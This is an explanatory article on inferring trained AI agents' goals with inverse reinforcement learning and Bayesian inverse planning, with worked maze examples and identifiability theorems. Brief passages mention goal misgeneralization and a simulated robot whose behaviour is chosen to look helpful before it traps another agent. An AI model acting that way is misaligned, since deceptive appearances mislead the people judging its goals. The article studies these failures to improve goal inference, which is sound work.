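# Inferring the goals of trained AI agents with Bayesian inverse planning and inverse reinforcement learning

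## What is inferred, and how a trained agent differs from a person

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's reward function, the quantity it acts to maximize, from its behavior. Bayesian inverse planning is a closely related method from cognitive science. The observer lists possible goals, calculates how likely a planner with each goal would be to act as the observed agent did, and converts these likelihoods into a probability for each goal.

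Researchers built both methods to infer what people and animals want, since nobody can observe their reward functions directly. The same methods apply to trained artificial agents, such as a neural network that plays a video game. The developers of such an agent know what they rewarded, but they may not know which objective it pursues in situations that training never covered.

### The vocabulary, in one small maze

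Both methods usually describe the agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process (MDP), a standard model of step-by-step decisions. One example is a T-shaped maze of four squares. The agent starts at the foot of the T. The junction is above the start, with a red square to its left and a green square to its right.

The state is the square the agent stands on. The actions are up, down, left and right. The transitions give the probability of each next state after each action. In this maze, every move succeeds unless a wall blocks it, in which case the agent stays where it is. The reward is a number for each state, 1 for the green square, where the episode ends, and 0 for the others. A discount of 0.9 shrinks a reward by a tenth for every step the agent takes to reach it. A policy is the rule, possibly random, that the agent uses to pick an action in each state.

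With these numbers, the junction is worth 0.9 to an agent that acts optimally, because green is one step away. The start and the red square are each two steps from green, so they are worth 0.81. The action value, Q, is the total discounted reward an agent gets by taking a particular action now and acting optimally afterwards. At the junction, Q is 0.9 for turning right, 0.81 for bumping into the wall above (which wastes one step), and 0.729 for going left or back down.

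A planner computes Q from the reward, then prefers actions with a high Q. In the inverse problem, an observer sees the agent's behaviour and has to infer the reward. The step up from the start doesn't help the observer decide between red and green, because an agent bound for either square has to take it. The right turn at the junction is evidence for green, because it would be a mistake for an agent bound for red.

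### The inverse problem and its many answers

Stuart Russell posed the inverse reinforcement learning problem in 1998, and Ng and Russell (2000) worked out its mathematics in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. In their version, the observer knows everything about the MDP except the reward, assumes the agent's behaviour is optimal, and has to find a reward for which that would be true. They had in mind both apprenticeship learning, in which a machine acquires a skill from demonstrations, and finding out which reward a natural system is optimizing. The second use is the closer precursor of the work on trained agents.

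Their central result describes every reward for which a given policy is optimal. Oh's lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* derive the condition in a few lines. When the reward depends only on the state, the value of an action under the policy π is

Q(s, a) = R(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′),

where R(s) is the reward of the current state, γ is the discount, P gives the transitions, and V(s′) is the value of the next state if the agent keeps to π. R(s) is the same for every action in s, and γ only rescales what follows, so neither affects which action comes out best. The policy is therefore optimal exactly when, in every state, its own action leads to an expected next value at least as high as any other action would. For a fixed policy V is a linear function of the rewards. The condition is thus a list of linear inequalities, and every reward that satisfies them all is a possible answer.

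Many different rewards can make the same behavior optimal. In the T maze, a reward of 10 on the green square produces the same route as a reward of 1. A reward of zero everywhere makes every route optimal, including that one. Adding a reward of up to 0.1 on the junction also leaves the route to green optimal, but above 0.1 the agent would gain more by staying at the junction and bumping against the wall forever. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy and treated it as the key issue in each of their three algorithms. Two of these require the whole policy (one for a finite table of states, one for very large or infinite state spaces), and the third works from a finite sample of the agent's trajectories. To choose a single answer, they preferred the reward that most sharply separates the observed policy from inferior alternatives, which makes the problem solvable by linear programming.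 This is a sensible convention, but the agent's actual reward may be a different one.

The assumption of optimality is another weak point, because if the agent turns left once by accident, the true reward no longer fits its behaviour. AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) explains that some assumption about how rewards relate to policies is unavoidable, because without one a policy carries no information about a reward. This assumption is called the rationality model. A common choice, used in *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (Chandra, Chen and colleagues, 2023) and many other papers, is the Boltzmann-rational model, in which the agent picks each action with probability proportional to exp(β Q), so better actions are more likely and serious mistakes are rarer. The inverse temperature β sets how reliable the agent is, and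 when β is zero the agent chooses at random.

### Inverse planning as a model of human judgement

Cognitive scientists arrived at much the same computation while studying how people infer each other's goals. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed that an observer does this by inverting a model of rational planning. The probability of a goal, given the actions, is proportional to its prior probability times the probability that an agent with that goal would have taken those actions.

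They tested the idea on animations of a dot moving through a grid 17 squares wide and nine high. The grid contained a wall, sometimes with a gap in it, and three squares marked A, B and C. They told participants that the dots were intelligent aliens heading for goals. In the first experiment, the animation paused partway and 16 volunteers rated how likely each goal was. The model penalized each step in proportion to its length until the dot reached its goal, and β set how reliably the dot chose routes with a low total penalty.

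The volunteers' ratings depended on small details of the layout. They thought B was a less likely goal when the dot went around a wall with a gap than when it took the same path around an unbroken wall, since a dot heading for B would have gone through the gap.

Baker and colleagues then compared four models of the observer. The first assumed a single fixed goal. The second allowed the goal to switch after any step with some probability, and the third allowed one subgoal on the way. The fourth was a simple heuristic that the goal is probably whatever the dot last moved toward. In a second experiment, another 16 volunteers saw the path up to its last pause and judged which goal the dot had at an earlier point. In a third, 23 volunteers watched complete paths and predicted the route from a new starting square. The correlations between each model and the volunteers' ratings, cross-validated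 to guard against overfitting, were as follows.

| Model of the observer | Goal judged midway | Goal judged in retrospect | New route predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal that can switch | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Fixed goal with a possible subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Last movement only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

In the first experiment, the margin over the heuristic is small, 0.97 against 0.96, and nearly all of it comes from trials in which the dot's latest moves fitted A and B equally well but its whole path did not. People remembered the detour around the gap and rated A nearly twice as likely as B, while the heuristic gave them about equal probability.

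Some dots went around the wall as if toward A and then stepped clearly toward B. Volunteers immediately changed their verdict to B, and so did the model that allowed goals to switch. The fixed-goal model still favoured A because the earlier evidence outweighed the step toward B. It fit the volunteers' ratings best at β = 0.5, compared with 2.0 for the switching model. The lower value assumes a more error-prone agent, which the fixed-goal model needed because it could account for a detour only as random error. Anyone who estimates an agent's rationality and goal together faces the same risk of treating behaviour as error when the model lacks the right hypothesis about the goal.

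These correlations are impressive, but they measure agreement with human observers. The experimenters made the paths themselves by choosing a destination and a way past the wall. No planner with its own goal produced the dot's movement, so no one could check whether a volunteer had inferred the right goal. The instructions also told volunteers that the dot was an agent. Baker and colleagues treated whether a moving thing has goals at all as a separate inference and left it for later work.

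### When the demonstrator is a trained network

In IRL, the demonstrator is the agent whose behaviour the observer studies. If the demonstrator is a trained network, the observer has several advantages that psychologists lack.

A trained agent's developers can look up the training reward, the signal they used to train it. They can often read its action probabilities too, because many policy networks compute a probability for every available action before sampling one. In the T maze, an observer could learn that a network gives a left turn a probability of one in ten thousand without waiting for the agent to turn left. This brings the problem closer to the setting in which the whole policy is available, which is easier than working from sampled trajectories, as Ng and Russell's third algorithm does. In a large environment, nobody can visit every state, so the observer still has to sample states,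 though not actions.

An experimenter can also restart a network as often as necessary, from any square, and rebuild the maze around it. Repeated runs help because one bent path to a goal might be a random deviation, while several paths from different starting squares that all bend through the same point suggest an intermediate goal. In Baker and colleagues' third experiment, volunteers became more confident of an intermediate goal as such paths accumulated. Varying the task also helps, because a reward that explains behaviour in one task by coincidence may fail in the next. Amin, Jiang and Singh formalised IRL over a sequence of tasks, in which a machine acts on a person's behalf and receives a demonstration each time it surprises the person by acting suboptimally. The aim is to keep the number of surprises low.

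*Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (Chandra, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses a simulated kitchen in which a robot and a living cube of cheese each have a favourite tile. The robot's reward can include a positive share of the cheese's reward, which makes it helpful, or a negative share, which makes it hostile. Chandra and colleagues computed near-optimal behaviour for a helpful robot and gave it to an inverse planner that assumed the correct planning model. The planner's output did not distinguish a helpful robot from an indifferent one, because the cheese had already reached its tile and needed no help. The researchers then searched for starting positions and moves that would make helpfulness obvious, and the planner assigned a high probability to helpfulness from the start. The same search could also produce a robot that looks helpful for half the scene and then traps the cheese against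 a wall. An observer who assumes that the demonstrator is only pursuing its reward can therefore be misled by behaviour that a person or process has selected for its effect on observers.

A trained network's errors may be harder to interpret than a person's. People make mistakes because of things like fatigue, forgetting, or a false belief about where the wall is, whereas a network's mistakes come from its training and may not fit the Boltzmann-rational model. In both the start square and the red square of the T maze, the best action is worth 0.81 and the other three are worth 0.729, so the model predicts the same error rate in both squares for any β. But a network that begins every episode in the start square rarely reaches the red square once it has learned to turn right. Its choices in the red square then receive little correction, so its errors could easily concentrate there. Some training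 methods also reward the network for acting randomly, in which case some of its apparent errors are behavior the developers chose to encourage.

The study of the dots also gives no reason to expect the softmax formula to fit networks well. Baker and colleagues tested the formula as an account of how people judge others, and left open how closely it matches the way people act, let alone the way networks do.

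### The training reward and the learned goal

When the training reward is known, researchers can train an agent, run IRL on its behaviour, and check whether IRL recovers that reward. But the training reward, which developers used to train the agent, can differ from the learned goal, which is the objective that best accounts for what the trained agent does. Researchers might be trying to recover either one.

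If the green square is at the right end of the T in every training maze, a network that heads for green and a network that turns right at the junction earn the same reward, so training does not favour either. If the colours are then swapped, the network that turns right goes to the red square. An observer who watches these new runs, and whose hypothesis space (the set of rewards under consideration) includes "reach the right end", should conclude that this is the goal. That answer is correct about the agent, but it would be marked wrong if scored against the training reward. A cruder method that considered only colours and looked only at the training mazes would answer "green" and be marked correct.

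So recovering the training reward is a fair test of a method only if the agent learned that reward, which has to be shown separately. A high training score is not enough, since both networks have a perfect one. Much stronger evidence is that the agent stays close to optimal for the training reward in mazes where pursuing a rival goal would take it elsewhere, though this rules out only the rivals that somebody thought of. In practice, researchers have trained agents that competently pursue the wrong goal in new situations, a failure known as goal misgeneralization.

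Taking the learned goal as the target avoids this unfairness but leaves the experimenter with no known correct answer to check the inference against. A network that turns right nine times in ten might be pursuing one goal imperfectly, or it might be alternating between two goals, as some of the dots seemed to do. Which explanation comes out as more probable depends partly on the rationality model. The experimenter can still test predictions by inferring the goal in some mazes and then forecasting the agent's moves in others. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2005) used inferred goals this way in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, predicting how an agent would act in new situations or after a change in its surroundings. An inferred goal is useful if it predicts such moves better than a record of the agent's habits does.

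An experimenter can also avoid the ambiguity by replacing the trained network with a planner, like the kitchen robot, that computes its actions from a chosen reward. That reward is the planner's true goal by construction, so the inferred goal is easy to score. However, the planner makes only the mistakes that the experimenter wrote into it. If those mistakes follow the same formula that the inference assumes, inferring the planner's goal correctly is weak evidence that the method would work on a network whose mistakes came from training.

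## How a probability distribution over rewards is computed

A Bayesian observer starts by choosing a hypothesis space and giving each reward in it a prior probability. The space can be very small. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2023) describes a game show in which a player, Alice, is trying to reach a gold, silver or bronze trophy, so there are only three hypotheses. In one round, gold and silver are behind a yellow door, bronze is behind a red door, and a key opens only doors of its own colour. If Alice picks up a red key, she is probably after bronze. In another round, gold and silver are behind a green door and a key opens only doors of a different colour, so picking up a red key is evidence that she is after gold or silver.

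To draw such conclusions, the observer has to work out what a planner would do under each hypothesis. For each reward R, this means solving the MDP to get the optimal action values Q*. The Boltzmann-rational model then converts the values into action probabilities:

P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q*(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q*(s, b)),

where the sum covers every action b available in state s. Multiplying these probabilities over all the observed steps gives the likelihood of the behaviour under R. The observer multiplies the likelihood by the prior, then divides by the total over all hypotheses so that the results add up to one. The result is the posterior, a probability for each reward given the behaviour. The chance that an action leads to a particular next state also affects how probable the observed path is, but it is the same under every reward and cancels out.

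### Two goals and three steps

Suppose there are only two hypotheses, goal A and goal B, each with a prior of 0.5. Every state has two available actions. Under goal A, the first action is worth 1.0 and the second 0.8, and under goal B the values are swapped.

At β = 5, an agent with goal A takes the first action with probability e⁵ / (e⁵ + e⁴), or 0.73. An agent with goal B takes it with probability 0.27. Seeing the first action therefore multiplies the odds of A by 0.73/0.27, which is e, or about 2.7. After three such steps the odds are e³, about 20 to 1, and the posterior for A is 0.95.

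At β = 1 the two probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45, so the same three steps give odds of only e^0.6, about 1.8 to 1, and a posterior of 0.65. Each step favouring A adds 0.2β to the logarithm of the odds, and each step favouring B subtracts the same amount. The observer needs a lead of three steps to become 95% sure at β = 5, and a lead of fifteen at β = 1. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, so no amount of data would help the observer distinguish A from B.

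An observer who assumes too high a β will be overconfident. If the agent's β is 1 but the observer assumes 5, the observer will report a probability of 0.95 whenever the first three steps agree, but will be right only 65% of the time.

β can also change which goal comes out ahead. Suppose the agent takes four steps favouring A. In a fifth state it then takes an action that is 1.0 worse than the alternative under goal A, while under goal B both actions are worth the same. The table gives the posterior for A after each record of behaviour.

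| Assumed β | Three steps favouring A | Four steps favouring A, then the costly one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 0.998 | 0.21 |
| 1 or 5, equally likely beforehand | 0.83 | 0.53 |

At β = 1, the step that counts against A could easily be a mistake, so A remains slightly more probable than B. At β = 10, an agent with goal A would make that mistake less than once in 20,000 tries, so B is more probable, even though each of the first four steps is a small mistake under B. The two goals are equally probable when β is about 3.3.

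### Giving β a prior of its own

In the last row of the table, the observer doesn't know β and considers four hypotheses, one for each combination of goal and β. The observer adds up the probabilities of the two that contain goal A. After three consistent steps, A has a posterior of 0.83, which is between the two values for a known β. These steps also raise the probability that β is 5 from 0.5 to 0.61, because a reliable agent is more likely to take consistent steps. Adding the costly step to the record lowers that probability to 0.09.

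Inferring β accounts for uncertainty about its value, but the answer still depends on the prior for β. Doubling every reward also doubles every Q*, so an agent with twice the reward and half the β behaves identically. The data can therefore determine only the product of β and the rewards. In the example, the observer could learn β because the action values were fixed at 1.0 and 0.8. If the size of the rewards is also unknown, the observer has to fix β or use a prior to limit the size of the rewards.

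β is one of several things about a planner that an observer could try to infer. Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Decision Modeling*, divide a planner's parameters into those the observer fixes by assumption and those the observer learns from behaviour. The first group can't be empty, since some assumption about how the agent plans is unavoidable. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put the agent's beliefs about its environment in the second group and inferred them together with the reward. An agent may head somewhere because the reward there is high or because it is too optimistic about where its actions lead, and these explanations are hard to separate. Wei and colleagues used a prior that favours accurate beliefs, which helps to some extent.

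### Bayesian IRL and its random walk

If each square of a maze has its own reward, a hypothesis is a list of real numbers, and there are infinitely many possible lists. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) introduced a method for this case in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They assumed that the demonstrator tries to maximize its total reward and that its policy stays the same over time. Because the policy is fixed, the observer can multiply the probabilities of separate steps. Their example of a suitable demonstrator was an agent that has learned its policy by reinforcement learning. They excluded one that explores with an ε-greedy policy, which usually takes the best action but sometimes picks one at random.

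Their likelihood is the Boltzmann formula, with α in place of β. They noted in a footnote that α is strictly another unknown, but they kept it fixed for simplicity. They also treated the formula's denominator as a constant and left it out when comparing two rewards. This makes no difference in the two-goal example, because both goals have the same pair of action values. In general, though, the denominator depends on the reward, and without it a reward could score better just by raising the value of every action. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024) include the denominator in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

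Ramachandran and Amir suggested several priors. If nothing is known about the rewards, the prior can treat every value within some range as equally likely. If most states probably have negligible rewards, a Gaussian or Laplacian prior centred on zero is better, and if the agent probably has a few valuable destinations, a prior with peaks at high and low values makes sense. They also proved that, given a complete and optimal policy, Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the single most probable reward under a Laplacian prior. The older method therefore favoured rewards near zero, although Ng and Russell hadn't described this preference as a prior.

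Since nobody can check infinitely many rewards, Ramachandran and Amir drew samples from the posterior by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk that visits each reward about as often as its posterior probability warrants. Their version, PolicyWalk, works as follows:

1. Pick a random reward from a fine grid and find its optimal policy.
2. Pick a neighbouring reward at random and check whether the old policy is still optimal for it. If not, update the policy, which usually takes only a few steps because neighbouring rewards have similar optimal policies.
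3. Move to the new reward if its posterior is higher. If it is lower, move with a probability equal to the new posterior divided by the old one.
4. Go back to the second step, and keep a record of the rewards visited.

The total over all hypotheses would be very hard to calculate, but it cancels out of the ratio in the third step.

The samples can be summarized by their mean. Ramachandran and Amir proved that an apprentice minimizes its expected loss of value over the posterior by acting optimally for the mean reward. The mean is less useful for identifying the agent's goal. If half the samples reward only the red square of the T maze and half reward only the green one, the mean rewards both squares, although no sample does.

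They tested the method on random MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states, using two demonstrators. One was an agent trained with Q-learning (a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm), whose training they deliberately stopped when it was still somewhat short of optimal. The other was a planner that looked only a limited number of steps ahead. For both, the estimated reward was substantially closer to the true one than the estimate from Ng and Russell's algorithm. This is encouraging, since neither demonstrator was designed to follow the Boltzmann formula. But Ng and Russell's algorithm assumes optimal behaviour, so it is a fairly weak baseline when the demonstrators aren't optimal.

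### Maximum entropy IRL

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assigned probabilities to whole paths instead of single actions. They described each state by a list of features, such as the type of road and its speed limit, and assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of these features. If f(ζ) is the total of the features along a path ζ, and θ is the list of weights, then

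P(ζ | θ) = exp(θ · f(ζ)) / Z(θ),

where Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ · f) over all possible paths. Paths with the same reward are equally likely, and the probability of a path rises exponentially with its reward.

The formula comes from the principle of maximum entropy. Many distributions over paths have the same average features as the demonstrations, and the principle is to choose the most random one, because it adds no preferences beyond those needed to match the averages. To find the weights, the observer starts with a guess and calculates the average features it predicts. The observer then raises the weight of any feature that is more common in the demonstrations than in the prediction, lowers the weight of any that is less common, and repeats until the averages match. The resulting weights also make the demonstrations most probable.

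Once the averages match, the fitted policy gets the same average reward as the demonstrator under the true weights, whatever they are. This guarantee is useful for imitating the demonstrator, but less helpful for inferring a goal, because it holds even if the fitted weights are wrong. The procedure also returns a single set of weights instead of a distribution, although a Bayesian observer can use its path probabilities as a likelihood.

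Ziebart and colleagues illustrated how the maximum entropy model differs from the Boltzmann-rational model with three routes between two places, all with the same reward. Route 3 splits off at the first junction, while routes 1 and 2 separate later. In the Boltzmann-rational model, the two turns at the first junction have equal Q*, so each has a probability of one half. Route 3 therefore gets 50%, and routes 1 and 2 get 25% each. The maximum entropy model gives each route a third.

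They also compared the models on 7,403 taxi trips in Pittsburgh that they had kept out of the training data. The maximum entropy model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, against 77.3% for the Boltzmann-rational model. The models differed more in the probabilities they gave to the actual routes. The average log probability was −6.85 under the maximum entropy model and −7.91 under the Boltzmann-rational model, so a typical route was almost three times as probable under the first. A Bayesian observer multiplies these probabilities together, so models that predict nearly the same routes can still lead to very different posteriors. The drivers were people, however, and either model might be the better fit for a trained network.

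### The causal version and its soft values

The path formula works less well when actions have uncertain outcomes. Ziebart and colleagues extended it to such cases by assuming that the uncertainty has little effect on behaviour. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show how the extended formula can fail. In their example, an agent can reach a state worth 1 by a safe two-step route, or try a shortcut that gets there half the time and otherwise ends in a state worth −100. The formula treats the lucky outcome as something the agent can choose for a small fixed penalty. If the agent discounts later rewards heavily enough, the formula predicts that it will take the shortcut, even though the shortcut is far worse on average. An observer using this model would count the sensible choice of the safe route as evidence against the agent's true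 reward.

Ziebart's later work fixed the problem by maximizing causal entropy, which is the expected value of −Σ γᵗ log π(aₜ | sₜ). This measures the randomness of the agent's choices in each state, but not the randomness of the environment. When every action has only one possible outcome, as in the T maze, the two versions are equivalent.

The resulting policy chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(β Q_soft), where

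Q_soft(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V_soft(s′),

V_soft(s) = (1/β) log Σ exp(β Q_soft(s, b)).

Gleave and Toyer set β to 1, but writing it out makes the two models easier to compare. The Boltzmann-rational model uses the same exponential rule and first equation, and differs only in the value of the next state, which is the maximum of Q*(s′, b) over its actions b. This is the state's value if the agent acts perfectly from then on, even though the model predicts that the agent will keep making mistakes. The maximum causal entropy model instead uses the value of the random policy that the agent will actually follow, plus a bonus for that policy's randomness.

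Suppose an agent's last decision is between actions worth 1.0 and 0.8. In the Boltzmann-rational model, this state is worth 1.0. In the model with an entropy bonus, at β = 5, the agent's random choice earns 0.9462 on average and the bonus is 0.1164, so the state is worth 1.0626. Both models give the same probabilities for this last choice, but they can give different probabilities for earlier decisions that lead to it.

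With the bonus, the turn at the first junction that keeps routes 1 and 2 open is worth (log 2)/β more than the other turn, so the agent takes it two thirds of the time. It then chooses evenly between routes 1 and 2, so it takes each of the three routes a third of the time.

If an agent prefers places with many equally good options, the maximum causal entropy model can explain the preference without any extra reward, whereas the Boltzmann-rational model may need extra reward in those places to explain it. The two models differ less as β grows, because the soft value of a state approaches the value of its best action.

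Either formula can be used with different methods of inference. For example, Wei and colleagues used soft values in a Bayesian likelihood and then searched for the most probable reward. Other rationality models can also replace the likelihood without changing the rest of the calculation. For comparisons between two outputs of a language model, the usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the odds of preferring one output depend exponentially on the difference in reward.

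### The cost of planning for every hypothesis

The observer needs Q-values to calculate a likelihood, and computing them from a reward requires solving a planning problem. This is easy with three trophies, but a random walk through the space of rewards may visit thousands of hypotheses or more. Bajgar and colleagues collected a million PolicyWalk samples for a grid of only nine squares because consecutive samples were so similar.

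They avoided the planning by running the calculation backwards. Their method, ValueWalk, proposes a set of Q-values and works out which reward would produce them:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, b).

At the junction of the T maze, turning right is worth 0.9 and the green square is worth 1, so the reward at the junction is 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0. This calculation doesn't require searching for the best policy. ValueWalk also uses the slope of the posterior to propose samples that are far apart but still probable. To compare the two methods, Bajgar and colleagues added the same improvement to PolicyWalk and measured how many seconds each method took to produce the equivalent of one independent sample.

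| Method | 9 squares | 36 squares | 144 squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| PolicyWalk with slopes | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |

On the largest grid, a thousand independent samples would take PolicyWalk almost three days and ValueWalk about 13 minutes.

On the smallest grid, PolicyWalk and ValueWalk produced matching posteriors from 50 steps of behaviour. Both were mostly concentrated near the true rewards, except at the square where the episode ended. That square's true reward was 10, but the samples also included slightly negative values. An agent may hurry to the final square because its reward is high, or because every other square has a negative reward and ending the episode stops the losses. The samples reflected this ambiguity, since the final square had a negative reward only when other squares did too.

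Variational methods are faster still. They approximate the posterior with a simple distribution, such as a normal distribution for each reward, and adjust its parameters to bring it as close as possible to the true posterior. *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chan and van der Schaar, 2021) introduced AVRIL, which trains a neural network to estimate Q-values while fitting the distribution over rewards. Its objective favours Q-values that make the observed actions probable, keeps the reward distribution close to the prior, and keeps the rewards and Q-values consistent with each other. AVRIL therefore never has to solve a complete planning problem for each reward. In Bajgar and colleagues' tests on three simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, it took one to five minutes, compared with 2 to 19 hours for ValueWalk.

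This speed comes with a loss of accuracy. On the nine-square grid, AVRIL's posteriors for some squares were much too narrow, and they gave extremely low probability to the true rewards of both the goal and a dangerous square. Bajgar and colleagues attribute this to AVRIL using a single estimate for each Q-value and ignoring its uncertainty. The standard version of AVRIL also has no model of the environment, so it learned nothing about the dangerous square, which the demonstrator had always avoided. A version with such a model corrected this second fault.

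*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that AVRIL's uncertainty depends heavily on the setting that controls how strictly rewards and Q-values must agree. Small changes to this setting can shrink the posterior almost to a point or return it to the prior. The paper proposes a variational method that tracks the uncertainty in the Q-values, and reports that the resulting posterior closely matches the one from MCMC.

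Maximum entropy methods also have to solve the planning problem each time they adjust the weights. Guided cost learning, which Gleave and Toyer describe, reduces this computation by training a policy for only a few steps of reinforcement learning after each adjustment, then reweighting the policy's paths to correct for the incomplete training. Adversarial IRL instead trains the reward as part of a classifier that distinguishes the demonstrator's actions from an imitator's. Both methods have worked on simulated robots that are far too complex for PolicyWalk, but they return a single reward and don't indicate how many others would fit the behaviour equally well.

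## Theorems on what behaviour can and cannot reveal

As the data grow, a Bayesian observer's posterior concentrates on the rewards that fit the behaviour best, but no amount of data can separate rewards that predict the same policy, a problem called partial identifiability. Ng and Russell's degeneracy is the same problem for optimal agents whose rewards depend only on the state. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) analyses it for both optimal and noisy agents, with rewards R(s, a, s′) that depend on the state, the action and the next state. It assumes the observer has unlimited data and the correct rationality model, so its results set an upper limit on what any inference method can learn.

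### Two changes to a reward that leave no trace

The first change is potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. It assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state (zero if the episode ends there) and replaces the reward with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

An example environment has three states, Start, Middle and Goal, and a discount factor of 0.9. From Start, the agent can go directly to Goal for a reward of 0.5 or to Middle for a reward of 0. In Middle, it can stay there, with a reward of 0, or go to Goal for a reward of 1. The episode ends at Goal. We then shape this reward with a potential of 2 in Middle and 0 in the other two states.

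| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward | Original Q | Shaped Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start to Middle | 0 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Start to Goal | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Middle to Goal | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Wait in Middle | 0 | −0.2 | 0.9 | −1.1 |

The agent behaves identically under the two rewards, although they suggest very different motives. Under the original, the agent passes through Middle because reaching Goal from there gives a larger reward. Under the shaped reward, it is rewarded for entering Middle and penalised for going on to Goal. The behaviour is the same because shaping lowers every Q-value in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), and a Boltzmann-rational agent responds only to differences between the Q-values of actions in the same state. Under either reward, at β = 5, the agent chooses Middle over Goal at the start 88% of the time, and on each step in Middle it moves on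 with probability 0.62.

The agent receives 1.8 from the shaping terms on entering Middle and loses 2 when it leaves. If it leaves on the next step, that loss is worth 1.8 when discounted to the time of entry, so the two cancel. If it waits, it loses 0.2 per step, which offsets the extra discounting of the later loss. The shaping terms therefore add nothing to its discounted total, whatever route it takes.

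The second change, S′-redistribution, moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the action's expected reward the same. If an action leads to one of two states with equal probability, a reward of 1 for each outcome is equivalent to 2 for one and 0 for the other. An outcome that never happens can have any reward, since it doesn't affect the expectation.

Skalse and colleagues proved that, when β is known, two rewards produce the same Boltzmann-rational policy exactly when some combination of potential shaping and S′-redistribution turns one into the other. The same is true of the maximum causal entropy model, although the two models generally predict different policies for the same reward.

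This ambiguity doesn't matter to an engineer who wants a reward to optimize in the same environment, because all the candidates rank policies in the same order. It matters more to someone asking what an agent wants. In the example, no observation of the agent in this environment could show whether it values Middle for its own sake or only as a step towards Goal.

A trained network meets some of the theorem's conditions unusually well, because an observer who can read its action probabilities directly has exactly what unlimited data would provide. But the theorem also requires the network to follow the assumed formula with a known β. An agent trained with an entropy bonus until it is close to optimal should come near the maximum causal entropy policy for its training reward, and its developers know the size of the bonus. Other training methods give less reason to expect either formula to hold.

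### What an optimal policy leaves open

A perfect agent reveals less about its reward than one that makes mistakes at a known rate. If the reward for going straight from Start to Goal were −100 instead of 0.5, the optimal policy would be the same, since going through Middle was already better. But a Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 5 would go from taking the direct route 12% of the time to almost never taking it.

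Skalse and colleagues proved exactly which reward functions fit the behaviour of an optimal demonstrator that takes every optimal action with nonzero probability. The observer can give each state any value ψ(s), then choose rewards so that the optimal actions achieve exactly that value and each other action falls short of it by any positive amount. An optimal policy therefore shows which actions are best in each state, but not how much worse the others are.

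Trajectories from an optimal agent are less informative still, because they cover only the states it visits. The rewards in other states can be almost anything, as long as they don't make it worthwhile for the agent to leave its usual path. A Boltzmann-rational agent eventually tries every action, so its trajectories reveal its policy in every state it can reach.

Skalse and colleagues found the same pattern in comparisons, where someone judges which of two pieces of behaviour is better. If the judge's errors follow the Boltzmann formula with a known β, comparisons of all possible pieces determine the reward of every possible transition exactly, whereas a judge who never errs reveals only the ranking of the pieces. Here too, the extra information comes from knowing the formula behind the errors. A network whose errors follow some other formula also reveals more than a perfect one would, but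 an observer who assumes the wrong formula will misjudge the sizes of the rewards.

### Two standards of success and a wrong rationality model

Since no one can expect to recover the exact reward, a theorem about errors has to specify what counts as a correct answer. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used two standards. The first counts an inferred reward as correct if it has the same optimal policies as the true reward. The second also requires it to rank all policies in the same order as the true reward. They proved that two rewards rank policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, S′-redistribution and multiplication by a positive number.

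Skalse and Abate then supposed that the demonstrator follows one rationality model while the observer assumes another. The observer has unlimited data and finds a reward that would produce the observed policy under the assumed model. The assumed model is robust to the error if every such reward is correct. To avoid trivial cases, they also required that the observer would find only correct rewards if the assumed model were true, and that the assumed model could explain any policy the demonstrator might follow.

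| Assumed model | Errors tolerated for the same optimal policies | Errors tolerated for the same ordering |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the demonstrator gives every action some probability and the best actions the highest | A wrong β only |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | A wrong β only |
| Optimal | None | None, and it usually fails even without an error |

Under the result for the Boltzmann-rational model, an observer can be quite wrong about how the agent chooses actions and still meet the first standard. Suppose an ε-greedy agent in the three-state environment picks at random a fifth of the time. With two actions available, it takes the better one with probability 0.9 in both Start and Middle. An observer who assumes β = 5 concludes that the better action is worth 0.44 more in both states. The true differences are 0.4 in Start and 0.1 in Middle, but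 the observer still meets the first standard, which requires only identifying the best action in each state.

However, the inferred reward ranks policies incorrectly. Suppose one policy goes straight to Goal, and another goes to Middle and then waits there with probability 0.7 at each step. Under the true reward, the first receives 0.5 and the second 0.73. The inferred reward ranks the first policy higher because the observer overestimates the penalty for waiting more than fourfold.

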